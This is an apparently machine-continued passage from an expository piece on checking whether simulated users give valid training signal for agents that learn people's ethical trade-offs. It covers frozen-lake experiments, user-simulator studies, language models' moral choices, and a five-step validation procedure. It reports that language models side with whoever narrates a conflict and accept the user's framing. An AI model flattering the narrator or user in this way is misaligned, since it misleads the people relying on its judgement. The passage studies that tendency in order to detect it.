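A designer can check whether results with a program carry over to real people by training the same agent once with the program's help and once with a person's. Dagenais and David did this in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), using a task with no ethical content. The agent had to cross a frozen lake, a 12-by-12 grid in which 20% of the cells were holes. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

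Before training, an adviser rated cells from −2 (avoid) to +2 (go there). Each rating had an uncertainty u between 0 and 1, and the program combined it with the agent's initial policy, which gave each of the four moves a probability of 0.25. According to the program's formulas, a warning about a hole lowers the probability of stepping into it from a neighbouring cell to 0 if u = 0, but only to 0.16 if u = 0.5.

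Keeping uncertainty separate from the rating helps show whether a user who calls two ethical options equal finds them evenly balanced or doesn't know which is better. In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Dagenais and David (2024) point out the same ambiguity in a probability of 0.5, which can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that the adviser has no idea.

The table shows how many times the agent reached the goal in 10,000 attempts, which equals its total reward. Each figure is an average over 30 runs. Without advice, the agent reached the goal 698 times.

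| Uncertainty | Program, every cell | Program, holes and goal (20%) | Person, 10% of cells | Person, 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

In Dagenais and David's study, a person who rated about 14 cells did nearly as well as a program that rated all 144, provided the advice was certain. Advice made a statistically significant difference up to an uncertainty of 0.4, but not at 0.6 or above.

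These results don't show that human advice is as good as a program's. The person was one of the researchers and could see the whole map, and the researchers set the uncertainty themselves instead of measuring how sure the person was. The advisers also rated different numbers of cells, so the columns differ in the amount and placement of advice as well as its source. A fair comparison would have both advisers rate the same cells. For ethical trade-offs, the equivalent is to ask the simulated user and real people the same questions, then train one agent on each set of answers.

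### Which simulators train better assistants

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged simulated users by the assistants trained with them. They trained copies of one small language model by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. Some simulated users were made by prompting a general-purpose model to play a user, and another by fine-tuning the same model on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

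They then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing, such as a blog post, for at least five turns. At each turn, the person saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked the better one.

| Assistants compared | Wins for the one named first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8% |
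| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against trained with the role-player | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1% |

Training with the role-player therefore made no detectable difference to people. Using a more capable model for the role didn't help much either. On a benchmark built from real conversations, assistants trained with three different role-playing models met 57.5% to 59.2% of the requirements, and the differences were not significant. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulated user from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised that share from 60.7% to 64.8%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person.

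Giving the role-player real opening messages and a range of personalities improved the assistants' benchmark scores, though they still trailed the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. The human study included only the simplest role-player, so it doesn't show how people would rate the improved versions.

Swapping the simulated users gave the most useful result for a designer without a large budget. When both assistants talked to the simplest role-player, a judge model scored them almost equally, 88.5 for the one trained with it and 88.7 for the other. When both talked to the fine-tuned user, the scores were 72.9 and 82.5, respectively. People also noticed this difference, which did not show up in the first test. Replacing one prompted model with another, as Qian and colleagues did in UserRL, is a weaker check because both may be too cooperative.

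None of the tasks involved ethical trade-offs. A model fine-tuned on chatbot messages learns how people phrase requests and react to replies, but those messages rarely show how someone would weigh warmth against pollution.

### Language models' own moral choices

When a language model plays the user without being given explicit weights, its answers depend partly on its own tendencies, which can change with the format of the question. In *TPvG*, Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026) adapted an experiment in which a person can give up money to reduce the electric shocks another person receives. They gave text versions to 11 language models, including GPT-4o and several Llama and Qwen models, all well behind current models.

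When the models were asked once what they would do, they kept £0.36 on average, or £0.55 with a fuller description. When they were asked repeatedly how much they would spend on each trial, they kept about £7.30, or £4.86 if the text also described how the other person's hand moved after each shock. The wording also differed, because the single question was open while the repeated one asked for an amount. Still, a designer who checks a simulated user's priorities with single questions could get quite different priorities during training.

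The averages hide large differences between models. Two Qwen models kept nothing in any version, while GPT-4o kept £10 when the hand was not described and £3.19 when it was.

Zhang and colleagues report that people showed the opposite pattern in the original experiment, keeping more money as the repeated choices became more concrete. This is weak evidence of a difference between people and models, because the people faced real shocks while the models read text. Zhang and colleagues also say in their introduction that people kept less when the feedback about pain was real. A proper comparison would give people and models the same written task.

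Training a model on moral argument doesn't necessarily bring its judgements closer to people's. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to confirm that nobody could fulfil both of the conflicting duties in any of them. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical viewpoint. It then compared every pair of arguments in both orders and earned reward for the ones it preferred.

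They tested the trained model on other collections of moral questions.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the way the user frames the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to order, but no better at resisting the narrator and slightly worse at the fables. Its answers also used "must" and "should" much more often. It judged arguments less consistently, failing to settle on a winner in 47.3% of pairs from an outside collection, up from 33.5%. When it did settle on one, it agreed with human raters as often as before.

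A simulated user may therefore side with whoever describes the conflict, even if it gives the same answer whichever option comes first. In the energy example, the designer could describe a dispute over power once from the tenant's side and once from the neighbour's. If the simulated user supports the narrator both times, the agent is learning from the wording.

### From old dilemmas to new ones

An agent can predict a user's answers almost perfectly on familiar dilemmas and fail on a new kind. For example, a user might give well-being and ecology equal weight but never accept a well-being score below 2. If every plan in training scores at least 3 on well-being, the agent learns equal weights and predicts every answer correctly. Then, on a freezing night, it has to choose between a plan that scores 1 on well-being and 5 on ecology and a plan that scores 2 and 3. The agent picks the first because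 its total is higher, 6 points to 5, but the user picks the second. Testing the agent on a random tenth of the training comparisons would not reveal this error.

The 1,000 test comparisons in the 2024 simulations by Keswani and colleagues came from the same range of features as the questions, so the accuracy scores don't measure transfer to different material. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did test on different material, and found that the gain in consistency carried over but accuracy fell.

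The designer can test a weighted sum more strictly by checking its predictions about conflicts the agent has never asked about. Suppose a user's answers imply that one point of well-being is worth two of ecology, and one point of ecology is worth three of affordability. One point of well-being should then be worth six of affordability. If the user refuses that exchange, the agent has learned two separate trade-offs and can't combine them.

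### A validation procedure

The following steps check for these problems in an order that leaves the expensive work until last.

1. **Hold out kinds of dilemma.** Before training, set aside at least one pair of values that never conflict directly in training, one range of scores and one setting. Report results on these separately from results on familiar cases.
2. **Change the simulated user between training and test.** Keep the hidden values but change how they produce answers, for example by adding thresholds, a late change of priorities or an "undecided" reply. If a language model plays the user, test with one fine-tuned on human messages as well as with another prompted model.
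3. **Repeat questions.** Ask some again in the same session and some days later, with the options in a different order and the conflict described from the other side. Do this with the simulated user, the trained agent and the people in the next step.
4. **Run a small human study.** Recruit people who didn't build the system and give them the held-out dilemmas. Let the agent choose the questions for some of them and ask the others random ones. Include people who answer the dilemmas twice without talking to the agent, to reveal whether its questions change their views. Offer "undecided" and "decide for me" as answers.
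5. **Report the gap.** State how well the agent predicts simulated users and how well it predicts people on the same dilemmas, with the margin of error for each.

Step 3 needs a measure of how consistently people answer. Boerstler and colleagues count how often people give their usual answer, but this overstates their consistency when there are few repetitions. Someone who is asked twice and answers by tossing a coin would score 75% on average. The share of repeated pairs that match doesn't have this flaw, because the same person would average 50%.

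The share of matching pairs also shows how well any agent could do. If a person gives their usual answer with probability p, two separate answers match with probability

r = p² + (1 − p)²

and so p = ½ · [1 + √(2r − 1)]. If people's repeated answers match 76% of the time, p is about 0.86, and no agent can predict more than about 86% of their answers. The calculation assumes that all the questions are equally hard, so it is best to do it separately for easy and difficult ones.

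Suppose the agent predicts 92% of a simulated user's answers and 76% of real people's. The simulated user errs 2% of the time, so the agent can score at most 98% on its answers. People are less consistent, which limits the agent to 86% on theirs. This difference in consistency accounts for 12 points of the 16-point gap. The other 4 points come from the agent having learned people's values less well. More training might recover those 4 points but not the 12.

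A small study can detect the whole gap but probably not its smaller part. Suh and colleagues had at least 90 people for each pair of assistants, which gave margins of error of about 4 points either way. With 30 people per pair, the margins would be about 7 points.
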